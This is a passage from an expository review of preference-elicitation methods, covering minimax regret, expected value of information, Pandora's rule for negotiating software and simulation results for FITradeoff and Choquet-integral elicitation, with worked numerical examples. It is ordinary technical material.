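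They compared RIGA with an earlier method that keeps the guarantee by solving the problem exactly at every corner of the set of permitted weights. With six criteria, the exact method needed 25.1 questions and 27 seconds, with an error of 0.19 per cent. RIGA, with a looser tolerance, needed 14.1 questions and 0.4 seconds, with an error of 0.71 per cent. For Choquet integrals with four or more criteria, the exact method exceeded its 30-minute limit.

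### Finding the best act and proving it

Suppose again that w is really 0.7. After the first answer the analyst recommends P, which is the best option, so the true loss from stopping is already zero. But the analyst can guarantee only that the loss is at most 0.05, because w could still be 0.5 for all the analyst knows. The second question is needed only to prove that P is best.

Wang and Boutilier found the same gap in simulations. A bidder in three simultaneous auctions could bid low, medium or high in each, which gives 27 acts. After five questions, the recommended act was on average within 0.1 of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Minimax regret took up to 20 questions to fall below 0.1, and by then the true loss was close to zero.

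Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied sequences of decisions. In a Markov decision process, each action brings a reward and leads to a new state with a known probability. The acts are policies, which specify an action to take in each state. They generated 20 random processes, each with ten states and five actions, which allow almost ten million policies that fix one action for each state. Only an upper and a lower limit on each of the 50 rewards were known, and every question asked whether a particular reward was above a certain value.

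When its questions focused on the rewards most relevant to the recommended policy and its strongest rival, the software found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average. Proving that the policy was near-optimal took more questions. Minimax regret reached zero, which proves that a policy is optimal, in fewer than 100 questions. Because one figure is for a near-optimal policy and the other is for a proven optimal one, the difference between them does not measure how many questions went into the proof. The auction results are easier to compare because they apply the same limit of 0.1 to the true loss and to the guarantee.

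The proof required little knowledge of the rewards. When questioning ended, the intervals still had 68 per cent of their original total length. The software had asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones. A strategy that always asked about the widest interval reduced the total to 16 per cent, but it lowered regret more slowly.

Regan and Boutilier also tested a computing system that shares resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. After 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the combinations, both the true loss and the calculated minimax regret were almost zero. They used a faster approximation here that can underestimate minimax regret. Its error averaged well under 10 per cent in their random problems, but an analyst who needs a guarantee should not stop questioning on the basis of an approximate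 regret value.

All these simulated users answered without errors, and their utilities or rewards were drawn at random. In that setting, users who stop early usually lose much less than the guarantee allows. They cannot check their true loss, because calculating it requires the true utility function.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

After the first answer in the example, choosing P could lead to a loss of 0.05, but only if w is exactly 0.5. If every value of w from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely, the expected loss is less than 0.004. An analyst who tolerates a maximum loss of 0.01 would still ask another question, to guard against a loss that is unlikely to occur. Critics who favour the Bayesian approach argue that the analyst should instead assign probabilities to the possible utility functions and minimise the expected loss.

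Boutilier and colleagues reply that reasonable probabilities over utility functions are hard to obtain, whereas limits on utilities are much easier. Maximum regret is also an upper limit on the expected loss, whatever the right probabilities are, and some clients want such a limit. Procurement buyers, for example, have objected to methods that might lead them to overpay, even if the odds are low. Finally, caution matters less if a few more questions can reduce maximum regret to almost nothing, as happened in their experiments. But if a person refuses to answer more questions while maximum regret is still high, the recommendation can depend on whether the method minimizes worst-case or expected loss.

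Minimax regret also violates the principle that adding an option should not change the choice between the others. Suppose the analyst knows only that w is at least 0.2. If P and Q are the only options, P's maximum regret is 0.26 and Q's is 0.3, so the analyst recommends P. Adding R raises P's maximum regret to 0.4 and leaves Q's at 0.3, so the recommendation switches to Q, even though R has a maximum regret of 0.8. Anyone who uses the criterion should therefore remove options that the person would never consider before calculating regret.

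### The tolerance needs a scale

Stretching a utility scale changes the size of a positive regret but not whether minimax regret is zero. Suppose the analyst adds a consequence far worse than a miserable stroll, such as being struck by lightning, and gives it utility 0. If the miserable stroll now has utility 0.9 and the very comfortable one still has 1, all differences between strolls shrink to a tenth of their size. The sound umbrella's maximum regret at a 30 per cent chance of rain falls from 0.2 to 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.05, questioning would now stop, although the walker's choice is no clearer than before.

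A tolerance also requires information about strength of preference. A ranking of consequences is enough to choose between options whose outcomes are certain, but Boutilier and colleagues point out that it cannot show how good a second-best option is. If someone ranks three houses without saying how strongly they prefer one to another, the analyst cannot tell whether the second is nearly as good as the first.

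The tolerance is easiest to interpret when utility is measured in money, such as the amount a customer would pay for each feature. It is then the largest sum that the customer could lose by stopping. The tolerance can also be relative. One of the methods that Benabbou and colleagues used for comparison set the tolerance for choosing a starting solution at 10 per cent of the initial regret. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant does not affect a relative tolerance, but the person still has to judge whether the remaining loss matters.

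### Can the number of questions be known in advance?

The analyst can calculate the remaining regret after every answer, but usually cannot predict how many answers it will take to bring it within the tolerance. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) raises this point against a regret-based method from 2004.

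Boutilier and colleagues had already found a partial answer. If the analyst always asks about the midpoint of the widest interval, minimax regret is at most ε after n log₂(m/ε) questions, where n is the number of unknown utilities and m is a limit on the initial uncertainty about any product's total utility. For example, a product with ten yes-or-no features comes in up to 1,024 versions, but if the features' utilities add up, there are only 20 to learn, one for each "yes" and each "no". Suppose each lies in an interval of length 0.1, so that m = 1. Every 20 questions halve all the intervals, so after 80 questions the total uncertainty about any version's utility is 1/16.

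At that point the analyst can recommend the version whose utility has the highest upper bound. No other version's utility can exceed that bound, and the recommended version's utility is at most 1/16 below it, so the maximum regret is at most 1/16.

No such limit exists for reaching zero regret. If two options both have a utility of exactly 1/3, midpoint questions keep narrowing their intervals without ever proving that either option is at least as good as the other. Questioning would therefore never end under the exact stopping rule, though it would eventually end with any tolerance above 0. Asking the person to compare the two options directly would settle this immediately.

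In practice, strategies that concentrate on the strongest options do much better than always halving the widest interval. Boutilier and colleagues do not prove a comparable limit on the number of questions these strategies need, so the analyst has to choose between halving, which needs a predictable number of questions, and a strategy that usually needs fewer.

### A small regret for one list may be large for another

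The regret guarantee covers only the options on the current list. After two answers in the example, w lies between 0.588 and 1, and choosing P carries no regret. Suppose T, with scores (1, 0.1), and U, with scores (0.8, 0.7), then replace the old options. T is better than U if w is above 0.75 and worse if it is below. Choosing T could lose up to about 0.13, and choosing U up to 0.2, so considerable regret remains even though the same answers had eliminated it for the old list.

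This matters for the rules that allocate donor hearts. Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare possible policies by their overall results on six measures, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance that hearts travel. The available policies change with the patients, the supply of donors and clinical practice, so the researchers set out to learn each person's weights accurately enough to reuse them, instead of stopping once the answers identified a good policy from a fixed list.

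Accurate weights do carry over to new lists. If the estimated utility of every option is within ε of the true one, choosing the option with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε, because the estimate may be ε too high for the chosen option and ε too low for the best one. Zilberstein and colleagues set ε at 0.05 for results scaled to unit length. The 26 people who finished the survey answered between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of about 40. The accuracy guarantee assumes that people answer without error and that their utility is a weighted sum. Each person also answered ten further questions, and the estimated weights predicted 76 per cent of those answers.

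Minimax regret can also be used to learn weights if the analyst treats every conceivable combination of results as an available option. Maximum regret is then half the squared distance between the estimated weights and the furthest weights that still fit the answers, with both sets of weights scaled to unit length. To reach an accuracy of 0.05, the analyst must therefore reduce maximum regret to 0.00125. In simulations, Zilberstein and colleagues' method took fewer questions than this version of minimax regret. The comparison was about learning weights for future use, so it does not show that minimax regret is slow at choosing from a fixed list.

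## Which question should come next, and when is one more not worth its cost?

Which question the analyst asks next affects how soon any stopping rule ends the questioning. In the example with options P, Q and R, which are worth 0.2 + 0.7w, 0.6 and 0.9 − 0.8w, two answers established that P is best. The second answer alone would have been enough, because it showed that w is above 0.588, and P is best whenever w is above about 0.571. A poorly chosen question may not rule out any option. If w is 0.7 and the analyst first asks whether it is above 0.9, the answer is no, and any of the three options could still be best.

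### Random questions, halving and the strongest rival

The simplest strategy is to pick at random a pair that the person has not yet ranked. This takes no effort to compute, but it is as likely to pick a pair that would not affect the decision as one that would settle it.

Halving the largest gap, where the analyst always asks about the midpoint of the widest interval, is more systematic and reaches a given tolerance in a predictable number of questions. If w is 0.7, the analyst asks whether it is above 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, and the third answer shows that P is best. But the choice of questions doesn't depend on the options, so none is chosen to test whether w is above 0.571, the weight at which P overtakes Q.

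A third strategy compares the current recommendation with its strongest rival. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, call it the current-solution strategy. It works as follows:

1. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret.
2. Find the rival to which this option could lose the most.
3. Ask the person which of the two is better.
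4. Add the answer to the constraints, and repeat.

Before the first answer, the analyst would recommend Q, which could lose 0.3 to either P or R. Suppose w is 0.7. If the analyst picks P as the rival, the person prefers P, which puts w above 0.571 and ends the questioning after one answer. If the analyst picks R, the person prefers Q, and the analyst needs a second comparison, between P and Q. Viappiani and Boutilier report that the strategy works well in practice, but it has no strong guarantee on how much regret will remain after the answer.

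### Using the answers of earlier users

Jansen and colleagues suggest using earlier users' preferences to choose questions, assuming that the new person resembles at least some of those users. They tested this in a simulation that adds a third act, X3, to the example with eight consequences. X3 yields a1, a4, a6 and a7 in states s1 to s4, respectively. The four states are still equally likely, and the stopping rule is still pointwise dominance.

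When the pairs came in random order, the test found an optimal act after a median of 14 pairs over 100 runs. Jansen and colleagues then generated 100 earlier users with a Mallows model, which makes one ranking the most likely and divides the probability of any other by a fixed factor, here about 2.7, for each difference from it. They sampled rankings because eight consequences have 431,723,379 possible partial orders, too many to list conveniently. For each pair, they calculated the share of earlier users who had ranked the first consequence above the second. Presenting the pairs with the largest shares first reduced the median to 12.

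This strategy starts with the questions whose answers are easiest to predict. These questions still have to be asked, because pointwise dominance depends on the person's own answers, and even a safe prediction cannot replace them. A pair that almost everyone ranks the same way is also unlikely to turn out to be incomparable, and an answer of "incomparable" would add no constraint.

Jansen and colleagues say the improvement is modest because only three of the 28 pairs are incomparable for this decision maker, so almost any question yields some information. Under their model, the analyst also has little reason to adapt later questions to earlier answers, because those answers reveal essentially nothing about the remaining ones beyond what follows by transitivity.

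In the second simulation, half the users had rankings close to a particular complete order, and the other half had rankings close to its reverse. The overall shares are then of little help, because about half the population ranks any pair each way. However, a few answers are usually enough to show which group the new person belongs to.

To use this, Jansen and colleagues turned to subgroup discovery, a method that searches data for groups in which some feature is unusually common. For each pair (a, b) the new person had not yet been asked about, they looked for a group of earlier users who agreed with the person's previous answers and, as far as possible, with each other about a and b. They scored a group by n(p − p₀), where n is its size, p is the share of the group who rank a above b, and p₀ is the share in the whole sample. For example, if 120 of the 125 users in a group rank a above b,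 compared with half of the whole sample, the score is 125 × (0.96 − 0.5) = 57.5.

The table gives the median number of pairs, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Population | Random order | Ordered by earlier users' shares | Predicted from the answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 14 (4) | 12 (1) | not tested |
| Two opposed types | 15 (6) | 15 (5.25) | 11 (1) |

The medians of 12 and 11 are not directly comparable, because the second simulation had 250 earlier users instead of 100, used only complete rankings and kept the rankings within each type closer to that type's central ranking. The first simulation also favoured the guided strategy, because the new person's ranking was exactly the population's central ranking. All the users were artificial, and both simulations concerned a single small decision.

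The third act also makes the problem look harder than it is. With equal probabilities, X3 always has the same expected utility as X2, because it yields the same four consequences in reverse order. The four state-by-state questions from the original example would therefore still identify X1, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge. Those questions were chosen by looking at the acts, whereas the guided strategies used only other people's rankings. In the first simulation, the difference between 4 questions and 12 was much larger than that between 12 and 14.

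Jansen and colleagues leave combining the two sources of information to future research. The analyst could predict the person's whole preference system and then choose the series of questions that would settle the decision soonest if the prediction were right. The researchers expect this to be very hard to compute exactly, though simpler approximations should be possible.

### The expected value of information

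One established measure already takes account of both the likely answers and the available acts. The expected value of information is the expected gain in the quality of the decision from asking a question, before its cost is subtracted. It requires probabilities for the compatible utility functions, which may come from data on earlier users. The analyst calculates it in four steps:

1. Find the act with the highest expected utility on current knowledge, averaging over the compatible utility functions.
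2. For each possible answer, update the probabilities and find the act that would then be best.
3. Average the expected utilities of these acts, weighting each by the probability of the answer.
4. Subtract the expected utility of the act from step 1.

Suppose every value of w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Q is then the best recommendation, with an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0.55 for P and 0.5 for R. The analyst considers asking which criterion weighs more. If the answer is the first, w averages 0.75 and P becomes the best recommendation, with an expected utility of 0.725. If the answer is the second, w averages 0.25 and R becomes the best, with an expected utility of 0.7. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected utility with the question is 0.7125. The value of the question is the gain over recommending Q without asking, which is 0.1125.

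A question has value on this measure only if at least one answer would change the recommendation. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, contrast this measure with measures of information gain, which reward any reduction in uncertainty about the person's preferences. Often only a small part of that information matters to the decision.

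An analyst without probabilities can use a worst-case version. For each possible answer to each question, the analyst calculates the minimax regret that would remain, then asks the question whose worst answer leaves the least regret.

### The best set to recommend is also the best question

Under certain conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask the user to choose from. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) proved this in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* for both expected utility and minimax regret. When the conditions hold, a website can show a customer the two houses they are most likely to want, and the customer's choice between them will also reveal the most about their preferences.

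The next table illustrates the theorem with P, Q and R. In the columns headed "as a recommendation", the person takes the better option of the pair. In the columns headed "as a question", the person names the better option, and the analyst can then recommend any of the three. The expected utilities are calculated with all values of w from 0 to 1 equally likely.

| Pair | Expected utility as a recommendation | Expected utility as a question | Maximum regret as a recommendation | Worst remaining regret as a question |
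|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and R | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| P and Q | 0.664 | 0.705 | 0.300 | 0.157 |
| Q and R | 0.656 | 0.707 | 0.300 | 0.138 |

Q is the best single recommendation, but P and R are the best pair in every column because together they do well over a wider range of weights. The current-solution strategy would have compared Q with one of the others, leaving up to about twice as much regret.

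The proof for expected utility is short. Suppose the analyst asks the person to choose from any set S, then makes the best recommendation given the answer. Let T be the set of these recommendations, one for each possible answer. Someone who can choose freely from T does at least as well as someone who receives only the recommendation that matches their answer. Recommending T is therefore worth at least as much as asking the person to choose from S.

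Now let S* be the best set of that size to recommend. Recommending S* is worth at least as much as recommending T. Using S* as a question is worth at least as much as recommending it, because the analyst can always recommend whichever option the person chose. So S* is at least as good a question as S.

The step from S to T also gives a fast search method, which Viappiani and Boutilier call query iteration. The analyst starts with any set, replaces it with T, and repeats until the set stops changing. If the analyst starts with P and Q, they would recommend P if the person chose P, and R if the person chose Q, so one step leads to the best pair, P and R. In larger problems, the search can end at a set that is not the best. With 506 options, Viappiani and Boutilier report that query iteration took 0.05 seconds, while an exact search took two weeks for the best question and two days for the best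 recommendation set.

Even query iteration is too slow for catalogues with millions of items, because each round evaluates every item. Vendrov and colleagues instead search over imaginary items whose attributes can take any value, then replace the results with the nearest real items.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The question asks the person to pick a favourite from a set of options that the analyst could recommend. The theorem does not cover other questions, such as standard gambles or trade-offs between criteria.
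- The set is the best question only if the analyst looks one answer ahead. A different question might be a better start to a longer series.
- The person always picks the option they truly prefer. For expected utility, the result survives in a slightly weaker form if each wrong choice has a small, constant probability. If errors are more likely between options of similar value, the best set to recommend is only close to the best question. The minimax regret version makes no allowance for errors.

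The second condition matters for an analyst who wants certainty. Comparing P with R gives the best recommendation after one answer, but it never proves that any option is optimal, so the exact stopping rule always requires a second question. Comparing P with Q ends the questioning if the person prefers P, and otherwise one more comparison identifies the optimal option. If all values of w are equally likely, starting with P and Q takes an average of 1.57 questions, and starting with P and R takes 2.

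### Stopping when a question costs more than it is worth

If the analyst can express the cost of a question on the same scale as utility, the expected value of information also provides a stopping rule. *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) applies this rule to software that negotiates for a person. The software subtracts each question's cost from its expected value, asks the question with the largest difference, and stops when no difference is positive.

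Suppose the person has said that the first criterion weighs more, and that every w from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely. P is now worth 0.725 on average, well above Q's 0.6. The analyst considers the second question from the original example, which shows whether w is above 0.588:

- If it is, the analyst still recommends P, so the answer gains nothing. The probability of this is about 82 per cent.
- If it is not, w averages 0.544, at which P is worth 0.581. Switching to Q gains 0.019. The probability of this is about 18 per cent.

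The expected value of the second question is therefore 0.176 × 0.0191, or about 0.0034. The first question was worth 0.1125, more than thirty times as much. If each question costs 0.01, the analyst should ask the first and skip the second. An analyst who uses minimax regret with a tolerance of 0.01 would ask both, because P's maximum regret is still 0.05 after the first answer.

The low value of the second question depends on the assumed probabilities. If earlier users' weights suggested that w was spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.65, the same question would be worth about 0.011, just enough to justify asking it at a cost of 0.01.

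### Pandora's rule for negotiation

Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, describe a setting in which the analyst can work out the best series of questions, not just the best next one. Their software negotiates for a person. It has an independent probability distribution for the person's utility for each possible deal, and an estimate of the chance that the other side will accept. At any point it can ask for the exact utility of one deal, at a cost. It may propose or accept only deals it has asked about.

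The software works as follows:

1. Value each deal with a known utility U at pU + (1 − p)α, where p is the chance that the other side accepts and α is the utility that the software expects if the other side refuses. Walking away counts as a known deal.
2. Give each remaining deal an index z. If x is the deal's uncertain value, calculated as in step 1, and c is the cost of asking, then z is the number for which the expected value of max(0, x − z) equals c.
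3. If the highest index is above the best known value, ask about that deal and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, stop asking and proceed with the best known deal.

The index is the known value at which asking about the deal and not asking would give the same expected reward. Baarslag and Gerding took the rule from Pandora's problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. Pandora faces closed boxes with uncertain prizes, pays a fee for each box she opens, and keeps one prize. Weitzman proved that she gets the highest expected reward by opening boxes from the highest index to the lowest and stopping when a prize she has found exceeds every remaining index.

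In their example, software is buying a computer program for a customer named Alice. Leaving without a deal is worth 0.2, each question costs 0.2, and the negotiation is nearly over, so α is also 0.2. All utilities within each range are equally likely.

| Deal | Alice's utility | Chance of acceptance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

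For deal 1, the equation in step 2 is (1 − z)²/2 = 0.2, which gives z ≈ 0.37. The software therefore asks Alice about deal 1 first. If its utility is above 0.325, the software accepts it. If not, the software asks about deal 3 and proposes it whatever the answer. It never asks about deal 2. Deals 1 and 2 have the same average utility, but deal 1 could turn out to be excellent, and if it turns out to be bad, the software can still choose another deal.

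This strategy gives Alice an expected utility of about 0.353 after costs. She would do better if the software accepted deal 2 without asking anything, since it is worth 0.5 on average and never less than 0.4. The model rules this out by requiring the software to learn a deal's utility before agreeing to it. Baarslag and Gerding impose this requirement so that Alice never accepts a deal worse than no deal, but deal 2 carries no such risk. Their rule is therefore optimal only among strategies that ask before agreeing, and in this example that restriction loses Alice more utility than she gains from the order of the questions.

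Baarslag and Gerding tested their rule in 200 simulated negotiations with ten possible deals each, repeating each one ten times. They compared it with asking about everything, asking at random, and asking about the deals with the highest expected value after costs. Their rule did best for question costs between 0.1 and 0.7. When questions were free, it did as well as asking about everything. When questions cost more than about 0.65, the best course was to ask nothing and walk away with 0.25. The software's probability distributions were accurate by design, which would not be guaranteed in real use.

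Mohammad and Nakadai (2019), in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, object that learning a deal's exact utility may take many questions. A single answer could show that the deal is worse than another, and further questions about it would then be wasted. Their software asks only whether a deal's utility is above some level, and chooses the deal and the level that maximise the value of the answer.

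### Why looking one question ahead can stop too soon

In Pandora's problem, a box's index is above the best known value exactly when opening that box alone is worth its fee. Looking one box ahead therefore never makes Pandora stop too soon, though it can make her open the boxes in the wrong order. If Alice's software looked only one question ahead, it would choose deal 3, with an expected utility of 0.325 after costs, over deal 1, with 0.32. Trying deal 1 first and keeping deal 3 in reserve would raise the expected utility to 0.353.

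When each question reveals only part of what the analyst needs to know, an analyst who looks only one question ahead can also stop too early. Suppose a renter is choosing between two houses. The first is worth 0.8. The second is worth 0.5 if the renter cares about a garden, plus another 0.5 if they care about a study. The renter is equally likely to care or not care about each feature, independently of the other. The second house is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so the analyst would recommend the first.

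If the analyst asks about the garden, the second house is worth 0.75 on average after a yes, which is still less than 0.8, and 0.25 after a no. Neither answer changes the recommendation, so the question has no value by itself. The same is true of the question about the study. An analyst who looks only one question ahead would therefore stop immediately, however little effort the questions took.

Together, however, the two questions are valuable. There is a one in four chance that the renter wants both features, in which case the second house is worth 1 and switching to it gains 0.2, so the expected gain is 0.05. If each question costs 0.01 and the analyst asks the second only after a yes to the first, the expected cost is 0.015 and the expected net gain is 0.035.

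For negotiations, Mohammad and Nakadai prove a general version of the first half of this argument. If neither answer to a question about a deal would change the deal's place in the software's planned order of proposals, the question has zero value. This holds even if the answer would make a later question valuable.

The full solution is to plan for every possible series of questions and answers, but Baarslag and Kaisers point out that this is generally intractable. An analyst can still guard against stopping too soon by calculating the value of learning the person's preferences completely, since no series of questions can be worth more than that. In the example with P, Q and R, learning w exactly after the first answer would be worth only 0.0036, so if each question costs 0.01, the analyst can stop without considering longer series. For the two houses, complete knowledge would be worth 0.05,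 five times the cost of a question, so the analyst should look at least two questions ahead before stopping.

Complete knowledge of the user's preferences is worth nothing exactly when the current recommendation is best with probability 1. If questions are free, stopping only at that point is therefore the same as waiting for a necessarily optimal act, except that it ignores utility functions with zero probability.

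## How many questions does early stopping save?

The saving depends on how many questions the analyst would otherwise have asked. In the example with eight consequences, stopping after four labelled answers saves 86 per cent of the questions needed to label every pair, and more than 99 per cent of those needed to ask about every pair and exchange directly.

The shortest possible proof also takes four answers. All eight consequences occur in the two acts, and if the analyst never asked about one of them, its utility could still be high or low enough to reverse the decision. Every consequence therefore has to appear in at least one question, and each question covers only two.

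### Benchmarks for criteria weights

When options differ on several weighted criteria, the analyst can compare the number of questions asked with the fewest that would fix all the weights. With N criteria, N − 1 exact points of indifference are enough, because the weights add up to 1. *Evaluation of Flexible and Interactive Tradeoff Method Based on Numerical Simulation Experiments* uses this benchmark and a larger one, 3(N − 1), which allows two easier preference questions before each point of indifference. For five criteria, the benchmarks are 4 and 12 questions. Neither includes the questions needed to rank the weights first. If the person compares two weights at a time, ranking five can take seven comparisons and ranking fifteen can take more than forty.

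A point of indifference fixes the ratio of two weights exactly, whereas a preference only shows which side of some value the ratio is on. An analyst who asks only about preferences needs seven questions to narrow a ratio's range to less than 0.01 by repeated halving, or 28 for the four ratios between five criteria. Twelve preference questions are therefore three times the four indifference questions needed at minimum, but fewer than half the 28 preference questions needed to fix the weights approximately.

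The shortest proof is again a stricter benchmark, but an analyst can calculate it only in hindsight. In the choice between P, Q and R, one answer can prove that P is best, but proving that Q is best takes at least two, because w has to lie between two thresholds. The simulation studies below measure how much early stopping saves compared with other procedures. They don't report the length of the shortest proof, so they don't show how many more questions a perfect choice of questions would have saved.

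### Fourteen million random problems

The same study tested FITradeoff, a method in which the decision maker answers preference questions about criteria weights until only one option can still be best. The researchers generated 14.4 million random problems, divided equally among 120 scenarios. The problems had 3 to 15 criteria and 5 to 70 options. In one set of scenarios all the weights were equal, and in the others the largest weight was 1.5, 4 or 10 times the smallest. The simulated decision makers always answered according to their true weights.

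Ranking the weights was enough to settle 5 per cent of the problems. It left at most five options in 81 per cent and at most eight in 97 per cent. The options that remain at this stage don't depend on how uneven the weights are, because a given ranking always produces the same constraints.

The number of further questions does depend on the weights. The next table gives the share of problems that FITradeoff settled within each benchmark. "Nearly equal" means the largest weight was 1.5 times the smallest, and "uneven" means it was 4 times as large.

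| Criteria | Questions, N − 1 | Nearly equal | Uneven | Questions, 3(N − 1) | Nearly equal | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71% | 35% | 6 | 92% | 75% |
| 5 | 4 | 63% | 31% | 12 | 88% | 75% |
| 7 | 6 | 59% | 24% | 18 | 84% | 71% |
| 10 | 9 | 58% | 16% | 27 | 79% | 67% |
| 15 | 14 | 52% | 10% | 42 | 71% | 49% |

The conclusion depends on the benchmark. With five criteria and uneven weights, FITradeoff settled three quarters of the problems within 12 questions, but more than two thirds took more than four, the minimum for the traditional procedure. Those four questions are harder to answer, which is the main argument for using 12 as the benchmark instead. Even against that benchmark, the percentages slightly overstate how often the method saves questions, because they include problems that took as many questions as the benchmark allows. Making the weights even more uneven had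 little further effect. When the largest weight was ten times the smallest, 12 questions settled 77 per cent of problems with five criteria, and 42 questions settled 54 per cent of those with fifteen.

Nearly equal weights are easier partly because of FITradeoff's first question after the ranking. According to a later simulation study, *Effects of Holistic Evaluations on FITradeoff Method Using a Simulation Study*, this question tests whether the largest weight is at least twice the smallest. With five criteria, if the largest weight is less than twice the smallest, the answer places every weight between 1/9 and 1/3. If the largest is four times the smallest, the answer shows only that the ratio is at least 2, and the largest weight could still be anywhere from about 0.22 to 1.

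Adding criteria increased the number of questions needed far more than adding options did. With 20 options and uneven weights, 18 questions were enough to settle 90 per cent of the problems with five criteria, 68 per cent with seven, 34 per cent with ten and 12 per cent with fifteen. With five criteria and nearly equal weights, going from 5 to 15 options lowered the share of problems settled within 12 questions by 3 percentage points, and going from 30 to 70 options lowered it by one point.

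The random scores partly explain why extra options mattered so little. In a long random list, most options are worse than some rival on every criterion, so they can never be best. A real shortlist may contain only options that have survived screening, which makes each extra option more likely to be a serious rival.

### One judgement about the actual options

FITradeoff also lets a person compare the available options directly, which can shorten the questioning. *Effects of Holistic Evaluations on FITradeoff Method Using a Simulation Study* measured this effect on 120,000 random problems. The software solved each problem without a direct comparison, then with one right after the weights were ranked. In that comparison, the simulated person picked the best or the worst of a group of remaining options. The researchers repeated the test for every possible group.

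Picking the best option reduced the number of questions by 34 per cent on average, and picking the worst reduced it by 17 per cent, for an overall average of 26 per cent. If the person picks the best of five options, the software can remove the other four, but if they pick the worst, it is guaranteed to remove only that one. The reduction was larger when the weights were uneven and smaller when there were many criteria. The number of options had no significant effect.

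These percentages probably overstate the saving in effort. According to the study, a direct comparison can never increase the number of questions, which implies that the count leaves out the comparison itself. For someone who would otherwise answer 12 questions, a 26 per cent reduction saves about three but adds one judgement that may involve many options and criteria. Picking the best of all the remaining options would end the questioning immediately, but the person would have decided without the method's help. Picking the worst saves fewer questions but may be easier. In neuroscience experiments cited in the study, people eliminated options more quickly and accurately than they selected them.

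### Products with billions of versions

The saving can be large when the full preference model has many unknowns. Boutilier and colleagues tested minimax regret on house-buying and car-rental problems, with 45 simulated users for each combination of problem and method of generating utilities. The software asked whether the utility of a feature, or a small combination of features, was above a certain value. It chose features that affected the recommended product or its strongest rival.

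The house-buying problem had about 48 million possible houses, whose utilities depended on 160 unknown parameters. Minimax regret started at 40 per cent of the best achievable utility and fell below 5 per cent after about 120 questions. The software therefore asked nothing about at least 40 of the parameters. Cutting every parameter's range to an eighth, by halving it three times, would have taken 480 questions.

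In the car-rental problem, which had about 62 billion possible configurations, minimax regret fell from 18 per cent to below 2 per cent after 80 questions and was almost zero after 160. The saving over full elicitation is unclear because the paper reports 435 parameters when describing the problem but 150 when discussing the results. If there were 435, the software asked nothing about most of them, but if there were 150, it asked more than one question per parameter.

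The strategy of always halving the widest range did much worse because it asked about combinations of features that no available product had. Boutilier and colleagues also compared their strategy with one that calculates the effect of every possible midpoint question before choosing the next. That method was practical only for small problems with ten attributes, where it reduced regret at almost the same rate as their strategy. But it accounts for only the next answer, so the comparison doesn't show how close either strategy came to the shortest proof.

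Asking fewer questions helps less if the person has to wait a long time for each one. In the car-rental problem, choosing a question took an average of 83 seconds. Limiting the calculation to five seconds made the regret figures approximate, but the questions were virtually as effective.

### Weights for every group of criteria

A Choquet integral with ten criteria has 1,022 unknown weights, one for every group of criteria except the empty group and the full group. In *Incremental Elicitation of Choquet Capacities for Multicriteria Choice, Ranking and Sorting Problems*, Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani (2017) tested how many questions are needed to make a single choice with such a model.

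Each question asks the person to choose between two imaginary options. The first has the best score on a group of criteria and the worst score on the rest, while the second has the same intermediate score on every criterion. The person's choice shows whether the group's weight is above or below that intermediate score. The software picks the group and the score that reduce minimax regret the most in the worst case, considering only groups that affect the comparison between the recommended option and its strongest rival.

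The researchers ran 100 simulations with ten criteria and 1,000 options. No option was at least as good as another on every criterion and better on some, which made the test harder than one with random scores. After about 20 questions, minimax regret was below 10 per cent of its initial value, although the software had asked about at most 20 of the 1,022 weights. With random questions, regret was still above 70 per cent. Most of the saving therefore came from how the software chose its questions, since both procedures could have stopped at the same level of regret.

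As in the auction simulations, the true loss fell faster than minimax regret. After about eight questions, the true loss was below 10 per cent of the initial regret, while minimax regret was still around 30 per cent.

Benabbou and colleagues also tested their questions about imaginary options against direct comparisons between the recommended option and its strongest rival. On problems with five criteria and 150 options, both approaches brought minimax regret below 10 per cent after about 20 questions. The main advantage of the imaginary options was faster computation. With ten criteria and 1,000 options, calculating the initial minimax regret took 276 seconds with the standard method and 0.014 seconds with their specialised method.

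### When there is little to save

Early stopping saves the least when two options are almost equally good. In the choice between P, Q and R, halving the range of w proves that P is best after three questions if w is 0.7, but after six if w is 0.58, just above the threshold at which P overtakes Q. At 0.58, P is worth 0.606 and Q is worth 0.6, so choosing Q by mistake would lose only 0.006. With a tolerance of 0.01, the analyst could stop after four questions. By then w must lie between 0.5625 and 0.625, and choosing P would lose at most about 0.006.

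A near-tie therefore adds many questions mainly when the analyst insists on the exact stopping rule. Many criteria and uneven weights are a harder problem, because the remaining options may differ a lot in value. In the FITradeoff simulations with 15 criteria and uneven weights, about half the problems needed more than 42 questions. Many people would give up before answering that many, even if full elicitation would take more.

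The exact rule saves nothing if no act is necessarily optimal. It also saves less if the analyst needs the same preferences for other decisions, although the earlier answers remain useful. Benabbou and colleagues measured this effect by ranking 1,000 options on five criteria. Their software found the best option, removed it from the list, found the best of the rest, and so on, keeping all the answers. The complete ranking took less than twice as many questions as finding the best option alone. However, all these decisions concerned the same original list, and new options could require more questions.

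### Trials with real people

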